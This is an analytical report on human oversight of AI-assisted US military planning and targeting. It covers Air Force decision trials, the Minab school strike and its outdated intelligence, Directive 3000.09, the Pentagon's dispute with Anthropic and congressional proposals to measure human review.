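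A more convincing test would put all the plans into the same format and hide their source. Several experienced planners who hadn't worked with the developers would score them, and the Air Force would report how often these judges agreed. The judges should also score software plans that battle managers had edited. The published 97% is for the software's own recommendations, so it doesn't show whether the crews' changes helped. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. Her crew may have improved them, but people often lower the accuracy of a system that outperforms them.

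### What the weaker planner can still add

An expert who plans less well than the software may still be useful as a reviewer. Suppose 30 of 1,000 machine-made plans are unworkable, and reviewers reject 80% of those along with 5% of the workable ones. They remove 24 bad plans and about 48 good ones, so they make more mistakes than the software did. Yet the share of unworkable plans among those they approve falls from 3% to about 0.6%. Rejecting good plans matters little when there are dozens of others for the same problem, but it could do serious harm if there were only one workable plan and a minute to use it.

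Human review depends on reviewers being able to recognise a bad plan, which is hardest for the unfamiliar options that software is most useful for suggesting. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he automatically thinks of the RC-135, a crewed reconnaissance aircraft, when he needs to investigate something. The second trial made him consider satellites, which might do the job without putting the aircraft in danger. He also said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. Someone in that position can welcome an unfamiliar option without being able to tell whether it would work.

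Major General Luke Cropsey, who oversees the Air Force's command software, would limit this problem by keeping each use of AI narrow. Operators then have a fairly good sense of what the results should look like and can check them, he said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. Different specialists could also check different parts of a plan, with a space officer checking the satellite and a battle manager checking the aircraft. This would take longer, but it could use some of the 18 minutes that the software saves.

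People also have to set the aim. The trials supplied the commander's intent in advance, but in a war someone has to decide whether protecting a drifting ship matters more than carrying out a strike. If the staff state the aim badly, or the software represents it wrongly, all 300 plans for a problem may be viable but useless. An expert would discover this sooner by first checking how the software has represented the aim than by checking the plans one by one.

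Judging risk requires authority as well as knowledge. Ohlund explains in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that a battle manager can't order a space or cyber operation and instead prepares options for a general. The person most likely to notice an unsuitable sensor is therefore not always the one who chooses the plan. The general has to decide how much danger to accept but may see only a few options, and can't choose one that was left out, just as nobody could choose the missile site that the Missouri software dropped from its shortlist.

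Ohlund uses "human-on-the-loop" to mean that the computer makes and ranks all the recommendations and a person makes the final decisions. This person would usually be described as "in the loop", but Ohlund's usage draws attention to how much of the analysis the computer has done before the person decides.

### Longer chains and problems without a right answer

In May 2026 the Air Force joined the three decisions from the 2025 trials into one process, with different companies' software handling each decision. Operators acted as "expert evaluators", testing the software's reasoning and telling developers where it failed. Captain Adam Sochia said his team completed five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. The team had also had a week's practice, which may explain some of the improvement. Comparing it with a second crew that practised for the same week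 without the software would show how much of the improvement came from the software.

His figures also show that the saved time may go to more tasks, as it did for Sochia's team, which spent about 10 minutes on each. Colonel Jonathan Zall, who developed the model behind the trials, hopes instead that software will leave people more time for moral decisions and creative solutions.

Joining decisions together also lets errors build up. If each step were right 97% of the time, with independent errors that nobody corrected, a chain of three steps would be right 91% of the time, and a chain of all 13 battle-management steps would be right 67% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because real errors may be related and a later step may expose an earlier mistake. The Air Force was still analysing the results when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026)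 appeared, and Ohlund described only early trends in speed and the number of viable options.

Another trial, in July 2026, covered where to place forces and how to keep them supplied. In *Call 02 DASH* (2026), the Air Force Research Laboratory asked for software that could find gaps, weigh trade-offs and assess an enemy's counter-moves, for at most about $36,000 per team. Veteran operators wrote the scenarios, in which the rules of engagement changed during the battle. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that software measured the crews' performance as they worked, but gives no accuracy figures.

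Ohlund said the trials were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. The percentage of viable plans will be a less informative measure for such problems, because several plans may be viable but differ in how many aircraft they risk or how long they leave a base undefended. Equally competent judges may rank these plans differently because they disagree about which risks are worth taking, so a tool's score will depend partly on who judges it.

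## The Minab school strike: expert knowledge that did not reach the decision

Battle managers in the planning trials could reject a weapon that would not work in cloud because they knew the weather. The people who prepared the first US strikes on Iran apparently did not know that a building in Minab, a town in southern Iran, had become an elementary school. The US military had classified it as a naval facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. An intelligence analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019.

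Missiles destroyed the school on the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran. By late October the Pentagon had not published its inquiry, so most of the evidence comes from satellite images, Iranian records and officials who spoke anonymously to news organisations.

### Two missiles and several death tolls

Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths in war, collected survivors' accounts of that morning. Teachers had just heard that the war had begun and were phoning parents to ask them to collect their children. A teacher who was in the schoolyard said that a missile hit the school steps at about 11:16 and a second hit the building less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said that staff had moved some pupils to the prayer room after the first explosion, and that the second missile hit that area too.

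Given the building's military classification, the missiles most likely hit what planners had aimed them at, in which case more accurate weapons would not have saved the school. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes satellite images with signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres, one of them at the school. At least one of the weapons was a Tomahawk, a US cruise missile.

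The reported death toll rose, then fell as officials identified the bodies. Iran's state broadcaster reported 40 dead within hours of the strike, and state media later reported 168. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* gives 175. On 9 April Minab's prosecutor lowered the figure to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician from the clinic next door and a six-month-old foetus. Airwars has since identified 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. A United Nations mission also reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In July CNN attributed to Iranian state media a toll of 168 children and 14 adults, although the prosecutor had described 168 as the earlier total for everyone.

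O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average, and 13,000 in its first month. Nobody could investigate each site afresh at that pace, so the first day's strikes depended heavily on what staff had already recorded.

### A school that satellites could see

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials who said the IRGC complex in Minab would have been a deliberate target, meaning one chosen in advance. It was probably on a list that US Central Command had built up over decades, rather than added in the rush of the final days, so staff had years to notice that part of the site had changed.

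The change was visible in satellite images. Xinhua's *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNN's reporting, says that images from 2013 show the school and the base on one site. Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance to the school, and one from December 2025 shows people playing in the yard. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) reports that by 2018 the building had brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Erfan's newsletter is openly hostile to the Trump administration, but this passage summarises a Bloomberg investigation published in September.

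Brumfiel (2026), reporting for the US broadcaster NPR four days after the strike, found that the clinic was walled off from the base later, between 2022 and 2023. One thorough check in 2019 would have caught the school but not the clinic. A target list like this needs repeated checks because buildings keep changing.

The school could also be identified without satellite imagery. It had a colourful website and had appeared elsewhere online for years, and Albergotti notes that it could be found even by scanning Iranian business listings.

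An analyst flagged the changes in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. The tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays a similar account from a CNN source, in which a surveillance tool picked up the changes. The two accounts probably describe the same event, and the first is more specific because it gives a year and mentions an analyst.

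If this account is right, the analyst did what Vasankari asks of a human reviewer and supplied context that the targeting system lacked. But the correction went into a system that the people choosing targets didn't use, so it was lost to them, much as the Finnish mine hunters' labels would have been if nobody had saved them.

### An old database and its late replacement

The official database, MIDB (the Modernized Integrated Database), dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering changes by hand. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs it, is years behind schedule in replacing it with an automated system called MARS. The Decoder reports that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB, and that in the mid-2010s some target data for Syria were 10 or 20 years old. In 2020, Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies. When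 Bloomberg asked about the flaws, the agency's spokesperson spoke in general terms about how thoroughly its analysts work.

The problem with old data in Syria predates Maven Smart System and the recent staff cuts, which is important evidence that the military could have made the same kind of mistake without either.

Completing MARS might not have saved the school. According to Xinhua's summary, both MARS and MIDB showed that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use, which suggests that the newer system also held outdated entries. Moving an old entry into a new database doesn't correct it, so MARS would have to take in corrections from the tools where analysts record them.

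The New York Times (2026) reports that the agency had also historically given Iran's navy less priority than Iran's missiles, China or North Korea. President Donald Trump then made the navy a top target of the war. Assigning analysts sensibly for one year's priorities can therefore leave a force with poor information in another year, when a new order makes neglected sites a priority.

### Warnings that commanders set aside

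CNN, citing three anonymous sources, reported in July that senior officers knew the data were old. The sources said the officers had received messages warning that the intelligence behind the target list dated from years earlier and "needed to be re-vetted", in the words of Common Dreams, a progressive news site. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a later CNN article by Cohen, repeats two of the sources' claim that commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency". The military has not confirmed the sources' account.

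The sources also said that Pentagon leaders put heavy pressure on junior officers to deliver targets quickly in the last stage before the war and for weeks afterwards. Analysts couldn't update the information on every site, so they started with missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile threats. Many less urgent sites, including the Minab compound, still had old information when the war began.

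Updating the data on the launchers first was reasonable, since they move and could have killed American troops within hours, but that didn't make the remaining sites ready to strike. Buildings don't move, so planners could have delayed striking them until an analyst had looked at a recent image. The IRGC's sailors and equipment might have left the base during the delay, once the war had started. But whoever accepted the old data to avoid that also accepted a risk to anyone now using the buildings.

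A headquarters that knew its own records could have estimated that risk in advance, even though no single record looked wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that 400 of the first day's targets relied on records about ten years old, and that one site in 200 changes from military to civilian use in that time. Commanders could then expect to hit about two civilian sites. If updating a record took 30 minutes, 20 analysts could update all 400 in ten hours. The real figures could be much better or much worse.

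A warning attached to many records does not identify which site has changed, and people who see the same warning repeatedly tend to stop reading it. A commander may also have regarded it as a formality if earlier strikes on old data had gone well. This helps explain why an officer might ignore such a warning, but not why the system allowed the officer to do so.

### Optional vetting and a smaller staff

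Target vetting is the step designed to catch bad intelligence, but according to The Decoder, it is optional under US doctrine. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone started the formal vetting process for this one. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a new campaign, but that describes normal practice and doesn't show whether this target was vetted.

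Albergotti's sources described the usual routine for deliberate targets. Military lawyers examine the list, and would have removed the building if someone had identified it as a school. In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers recheck the targets. If they notice an anomaly, they ask for a closer review, in which computer-vision software compares satellite images pixel by pixel for changes. It is unclear whether anyone requested this closer review at Minab.

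This routine is circular because reviewers request the image comparison, the step most likely to reveal that a building has changed, only if they already suspect something. A reviewer whose old image matches an old description has no reason to request it. Running the comparison on every fixed target would remove the problem, but it would require more computing and produce more false alarms.

According to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff, who work to protect civilians, by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site. TribLive reports that Captain Tim Hawkins, Central Command's spokesman, denied that it had only one person doing this work but would not give another number.

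Some of this work could have provided information from outside the target database. Armed forces keep no-strike lists of places they must not attack, such as schools and hospitals. If the Minab school had been on one, simply comparing the coordinates would have exposed the conflict. A former Pentagon official told TribLive that the office had stopped updating these lists after the cuts, and that everyone knew the list was out of date even before then. By the time of the strike, the school had been behind its own wall for about a decade, most of it before the cuts. The cuts therefore made a late correction less likely, but they can't explain why the error lasted so long.

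Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was Project Maven's founding director, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that even in 2017 he could barely find people for the work. He also said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

### What the approving officer could have known

Retired General David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, EconoTimes reports. US practice makes this very likely, but his belief is not evidence from the inquiry. Nobody has publicly identified the approving officer or described what was on that officer's screen. Military Times reported that questioners were still waiting to hear whether anyone had verified the target. The same article cites CNN's sources as saying that Central Command had produced the coordinates using outdated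 intelligence from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

The Minab entry was a real example of the problem in the invented case, where a database still listed a clinic as a barracks. If the lawyers, analysts and commanders who approved the target all saw the same record, they were relying on a single source, however many of them signed. Checking that record can still catch a mistyped coordinate or an unlawful choice of weapon, but it can't reveal that the building is now a school.

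The reported age of the imagery complicates this explanation. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, says the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the wall was up and the playground markings were visible. If reviewers had such a picture, it may have contained evidence of a school. They may have checked only that the building was still standing where the record placed it, or the picture may not have been sharp enough. The seven-year figure may also be rough. CNN's sources speak of data more than ten years old, though they may mean the written entry and not the image.

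Even an officer who couldn't see the school could have noticed that the record was old. If the database warnings reached the officer who approved the strike, that officer had grounds to refuse it without knowing anything about Minab. Insisting on a recent picture would have been enough. Two of the most important undisclosed facts are whether the officer saw a warning on this record and whether someone more senior had already decided to disregard all such warnings.

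The law of war also requires more than a sincere belief that the target is military. Just Security, a US law and policy journal, notes that the IRGC Navy's buildings on the same block were a lawful target, so the issue is the school building. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that the military had to take all feasible precautions and "clearly did not", even if nobody meant to hit a school. The website and the satellite images support that argument, because they show that checking was feasible and would have taken little effort. The UN mission went further and said there were grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes.

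### From blaming analysts to blaming reliance on AI

Early suspicion fell on AI, partly because of the Pentagon's public dispute with Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Albergotti's sources rejected this explanation in March. They said analysts had either missed the changes in the images and the public information about the school or failed to enter this information in the database. They also said the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, not fixed ones it had already listed.

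Albergotti adds that AI "would not be likely to make" such an error, but that depends on what the software does. A program that compared old and new pictures, or searched the web for every address on the list, could well have found the school. A language model asked to summarise the target record would have repeated that the building was a naval facility, and perhaps made it sound more certain.

In September Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review blamed a combination of failures. Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026), a summary in a Russian newspaper, lists outdated intelligence, satellite images not updated in time and excessive trust in AI. Erfan adds the staff cuts and describes the trust in AI in more detail. Maven had cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes, and some Central Command staff reportedly expected it to flag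 stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it gave no such alert for Minab. In his headline, Erfan says that the Pentagon blames AI, but his summary describes people relying on software for a warning it didn't give.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Even if Palantir is right about its responsibilities, the staff may have misunderstood them. This would be automation bias in the form of an omission. The program brings so many data sources together on one map that a user could easily assume it also compares them.

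Central Command's staff may have expected Maven to check the age of the data, while Palantir considered that the customer's job. The databases marked the records as old, but commanders reportedly ignored the marks. Each group could assume that the problem was being handled elsewhere. More training in scepticism towards AI would help only a little unless someone was also explicitly assigned to check that each record was current.

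The March and September accounts mostly concern different stages. Albergotti's sources explained how a wrong entry came to exist, while the officials in Bloomberg's report also explained why nobody caught it. But the accounts conflict over whether AI helped select this target. EconoTimes says Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site, whereas Albergotti's sources thought AI had little to do with fixed targets. The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times says Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with other software to identify points of interest.

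"Recommended" could mean several things here. The software may have detected activity at the site and proposed it as a new target, which seems unlikely because the site had long been on the list. It may have moved an existing entry up the order for the first day, or matched that entry with a Tomahawk. In the last two cases, a person entered the error, and the software gave the entry a higher priority or made it quicker to act on. If Maven tags every piece of data, as its supporters say, its logs should show which of these happened.

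It is also hard to tell how much Maven's speed reduced the checking. A slower process might have given an analyst time to search for the school online, or staff might have spent the extra hours copying the old coordinates between programs. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that forces use such systems mainly to generate as many potentially valuable targets as possible. If so, the time the software saved went into longer target lists, and staff could process more sites but also had more to check.

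### An inquiry without a published result

A US official told Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had struck the school site. By 11 March a preliminary inquiry pointed to US responsibility, and The Washington Post (2026) also reported this from its own sources. People briefed on the inquiry said it had not yet established why staff used outdated information or who failed to verify it, according to The New York Times' *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*.

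The investigating officer, a general from outside Central Command, submitted a first version of the report in April, which then stayed with Central Command. A US official told Cohen the delay reflected failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. About two dozen Democratic senators replied that nothing justified withholding an unclassified account.

Cohen's sources also objected to the incomplete damage assessment, which bears more directly on later strikes. US analysts assess damage in stages after an attack. They completed two within a week, but by early July nobody had ordered the third, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency normally studies all the relevant images and other intelligence. The sources said this was unprecedented for such a prominent strike. The US official answered that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage.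 One of the sources thought both could have gone ahead together, since the agency's analysis would have supplied evidence without deciding who was at fault.

According to the same sources, Central Command also restricted access to interviews with people involved in the strike to a handful of officers, while other commanders were still attacking Iran. An investigation has good reasons to protect witnesses' statements, but the sources reasonably argued that staff checking other old entries could have used the technical findings, such as which databases lacked a connection, to look for similar errors straight away.

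The United States has come close to accepting responsibility but has not officially done so. Airwars writes that in June the US position was still that the attack "correlated" with US strikes on an IRGC base. In a separate record, Airwars (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, was responding to a list of damaged schools and health facilities in Iran when he denied that US weapons had hit 38 of them. Minab was the exception. Trump, who at first suggested that Iran might be to blame, later told Fox News that old intelligence or a mistake was possible. He also said he didn't think there could be a conclusive report.

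The old classification and the physical changes to the site are now well established, because images and several separate sources support them. The evidence for the 2019 note comes from anonymous officials, but the Los Angeles Times and Bloomberg have both reported it, and one of CNN's sources gave a similar account. Only CNN's anonymous sources support the claim that warnings were ignored, since the other outlets were repeating its report. The evidence is weakest on AI's contribution, because the public has only descriptions of a review it can't read.

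### New checks at Central Command

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Erfan reports that Palantir has also given Maven a function that re-reviews the intelligence behind a target. Its stated purpose is to find reasons to disqualify the target and "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". The addition doesn't prove that the old version was defective, but staff now have some basis for the expectation they reportedly had in February.

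Whether the new checks would catch another Minab depends on what they read. The public descriptions don't say. Minab itself provides a useful test, because the history of its buildings is known:

| What an AI check reads | Could it reveal the school? | Could it reveal the clinic? |
|---|---|---|
| The target record alone | No, only that the record was old | No, only that the record was old |
| The analyst's 2019 note | Yes | No, the wall came later |
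| Satellite images from 2018 | Yes | No |
| Satellite images from late 2025 | Yes | Probably |
| The school's website and business listings | Yes | Unknown |

Software that read only the record, as in the first row, would add no independent warning, because MIDB and MARS already marked the data as old. Palantir's phrase "underlying intelligence" suggests that the new function also checks the material that supports the record. This would help where two sources already in Maven contradict each other, but not where every source in the system is old or where the contradicting note is in a tool that Maven can't access.

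The Decoder reports that some targeting experts favour automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps. This check would be independent of the military's own records, but a listing may be years out of date or give the wrong location, and some schools have no listing. An enemy who learned of the check could also register a false school at a missile depot. A match should therefore lead an analyst to look at a recent picture, but shouldn't by itself clear a target or remove it.

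Even an imperfect check could save a lot of work. If ten of 1,000 listed sites had become civilian, and the software flagged nine of them along with 5% of the other 990, analysts would have about 59 sites to examine. At 30 minutes per site, 20 analysts could finish in about an hour and a half, compared with 25 hours for the whole list. They would also know what to look for if the software flagged a specific feature, such as a playground, instead of giving a general warning about old data.

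One changed site would remain among the 941 unflagged sites. Staff might then examine those sites less carefully than before, as people tend to do when automation is usually right. Central Command could measure this by planting errors in practice lists, provided some are errors the software is likely to miss.

A better alert would also have to change what commanders do. According to CNN, the February warnings were correct and commanders bypassed them. Central Command could keep a flagged target off the strike list until a named analyst has compared it with a recent image, and require any officer who overrides that hold to record a reason. Nobody has said publicly whether Central Command's tighter procedures include such a rule.

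## Rules that require human judgement: US Directive 3000.09 and the dispute over its meaning

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on human judgement in the use of force, is an internal order on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, first issued in 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It has no rule that holds back a target until an analyst has looked at a recent image.

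The directive does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the phrase recognises the value of human judgement, but called the 2023 revision a missed opportunity to clarify it. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the term still lacks a clear definition.

### What the directive requires

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. It permits such weapons, so people may exercise all their judgement before launch, for example when deciding where and for how long the weapon may search. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a selected target, but "any tank of this model" does not.

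Developers must test both kinds in realistic conditions, against an enemy who takes countermeasures, and test them again after changes. The service that owns a weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for more testing. These rules address the problem that Maven's detectors had in jungle and snow, but only if somebody notices the change.

The services must certify that operators have trained on the weapon's capabilities and the rules for using it. Operators and commanders must understand the limits of its autonomy and what an enemy might do to it. Its controls must be understandable to a trained operator, show the weapon's status and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

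Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before the military fields them. A substantial change in the algorithms, targets or expected countermeasures triggers a new review. The deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the process to specific weapons.

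Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review. So are supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target only objects, not people. Patriot and Aegis seem to fit the second exemption in their automatic modes. It therefore covers some of the weapons whose operators have the least time to think, although these weapons must still meet the testing and training requirements.

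### Software that only recommends

The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". It covers a weapon system that points out possible targets to an operator or prioritises targets the operator has selected. A separate program that shows the same suggestions on a map, as Maven Smart System does, is probably not covered. The boundary is open to argument because the directive relies on a Pentagon dictionary for the meaning of "weapon system".

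Suppose Maven marks a vehicle, an officer clicks "accept" and an aircraft drops a guided bomb on it. A person has selected the target, so the bomb is at most a semi-autonomous weapon and needs no senior review. This is true whether the officer spent a second or an hour on the decision.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. DiNapoli, who criticised talk of the "loop", also finds a regulatory gap around AI in target development. The gap is partial because the law of war, the Pentagon's targeting procedures and its 2020 AI ethics principles still apply. One of those principles says personnel must exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care", but it is no more specific than the directive, and target vetting is optional.

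According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, draft legislation in the House of Representatives would require Pentagon guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. The uses covered include target development and the choice of weapons.

### An update due in September 2026

The directive did not change in 2025, and in March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still gave January 2023 as the date of its latest update. On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered a new version within 90 days, or by 3 September, and a review every year after that. By early December the Pentagon had not published the new version.

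The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for AI that is reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. The definition sets no minimum for the time or knowledge a reviewer must have to do this.

Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked the Pentagon how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by targeting recommendations as well as by weapons. He warned that enemies might deliberately trigger such accidents in hastily fielded systems, and that other countries could then restrict American use of their bases or airspace. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* more mildly recommends tightening the definitions in the existing text.

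The memorandum also rescinded the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, along with "associated guidance". The rescission appears to cover the rule against using AI to remove the human "in the loop" from presidential decisions on nuclear weapons. A Senate draft, discussed below, would write into law a ban on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

Rules that exist only as policy are easier to set aside than laws. A January 2026 Pentagon strategy set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing requirements that are not in statute, according to Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026). The directive isn't a statute, so its testing rules may be open to such waivers. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly would write the directive into law, which would limit how far a new version could loosen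 its rules.

### Similar wording in other rules

Other governments and international bodies use similarly flexible wording. Britain's JSP 936, the defence ministry's policy on dependable AI, calls for "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The wider British doctrine uses the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement". The British defence laboratory's six-item checklist, which includes time, is much more specific.

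The Political Declaration on military AI, a set of non-binding commitments that the United States launched in 2023, goes further on training. Kahn and colleagues write that nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. Under one provision, states should train the people who "use or approve the use of" military AI, so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias. The provision covers all military AI, including software that only makes recommendations.

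The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons produced a provisional text in May 2025. It would have states "implement measures to detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The text doesn't name the measures, but detecting automation bias requires comparing people's decisions with right answers, which few forces are known to do. Taken by themselves, the four provisions give a reviewer the following:

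| Provision | Time | Information | Competence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US directive | No minimum | The weapon's status | Certified training | Controls for switching functions off |
| Political Declaration, on training | None | None beyond training | Training in the system's limits | None |
| UN text, on automation bias | None | None | Not specified | None |
| JSP 936, "appropriate human oversight" | None | None | None | Implied by "oversight" |

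The US directive is the most detailed of these and requires much more than a person's presence, but most of its requirements concern the weapon. An operator could be certified, understand the controls and know how to stop the system, yet have no way of finding out that the target is now a school.

### Anthropic, the Pentagon and "any lawful use"

In 2026 the Pentagon and Claude's maker, Anthropic, fell out over who should set the limits on military AI while renegotiating a contract from July 2025. CSIS reports that the Pentagon demanded a clause allowing "any lawful use" of Claude. It also wanted to delete terms it had previously accepted, which restricted Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Anthropic refused the changes.

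The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which requires Pentagon suppliers to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work. Trump also ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

The government holds that elected leaders and the military chain of command should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. Under the June memorandum, contracts must ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that troops depend on. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* notes that this applies even if the company has safety concerns. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, also said the government had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily switch on another model on its classified networks. If that vendor had objected in the middle of a war,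 commanders might have lost the tool.

The case for Anthropic's limits depends partly on how easily the directive can change. The directive already allows fully autonomous weapons that pass senior review, and the Pentagon can rewrite or waive it without Congress's approval. A promise to obey the law is therefore weaker than a promise to follow the current directive. Contract terms would have stayed in force whatever happened to the directive. A developer may also know better than its customer where a model fails. But nobody elected Anthropic, and if every supplier set its own limits, the same operation might be permitted with one model and forbidden with another.

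Neither side's position would have done much to help the person reviewing a target. Anthropic's two limits, as CSIS describes them, did not cover software that helps people choose targets, and Claude was part of Maven during the war in Iran. Even if Anthropic had won the argument, an officer could still have approved a target nomination in a few seconds based on an old record.

The courts have ruled on the supply-chain label but not on the meaning of human judgement. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's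 *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

Congress could set the limits instead. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) links the dispute to the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill. The draft would forbid using AI to track or profile people in the United States, or to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". Such a law would meet the objection that a company shouldn't make the rules, but the limit on weapons would still depend on what "appropriate" means.

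### Proposals to measure the review

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on a congressional hearing on 16 September, about two weeks after the deadline for the new directive. Witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The Minab strike supports their view, since a person probably approved it without knowing that the building was a school. A force that records only whether somebody approved each target would count that strike as properly reviewed.

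The Senate committee's draft, finished in June, goes some way towards letting an inspector check human judgement. According to the Arms Control Association, it requires that operators receive adequate monitoring data and be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. It also requires the system to keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets. The draft gives operators more information than the directive does, but does not guarantee them a minimum amount of time.

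It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This would help investigators find recurring errors, but it could make reviewers look better than they are. Suppose the repository holds 40 wrong nominations that reviewers caught and 10 that were found after a strike. Reviewers would appear to have caught 80% of the errors. If another 50 errors were never found, the true figure would be 40%. The repository would therefore need thorough investigations after strikes, including those that nobody has complained about.

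Much of the committee's text comes from the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. According to the Office of Senator Coons' *RAIDA One Pager* (2026), the bill requires a manual override until AI systems reach "a reliability threshold comparable to manned systems". Testing whether a system meets this threshold is possible in principle, but it would first require measuring how reliable crewed systems are. Project Maven's staff had no such reliability figure for their analysts.

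Equal reliability is also a doubtful reason to remove the override. Suppose a crewed system and an AI system each choose a wrong target 2% of the time, but operators with an override would catch half of the AI's errors and rarely reject a right target. Removing the override would raise the AI's error rate from about 1% to 2%. A better test for the bill would compare the AI with and without human supervision.

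Other measures also concentrate on the technology. The 2026 defence law requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The 2023 directive already requires a senior official to oversee work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. Neither sets a threshold for the people who review the output. Such thresholds could include a minimum share of planted errors that reviewers must catch in exercises and a maximum age for the imagery behind a fixed target. Inspectors could check the imagery's age in Maven's records, if the system tags its data as thoroughly as its supporters say.

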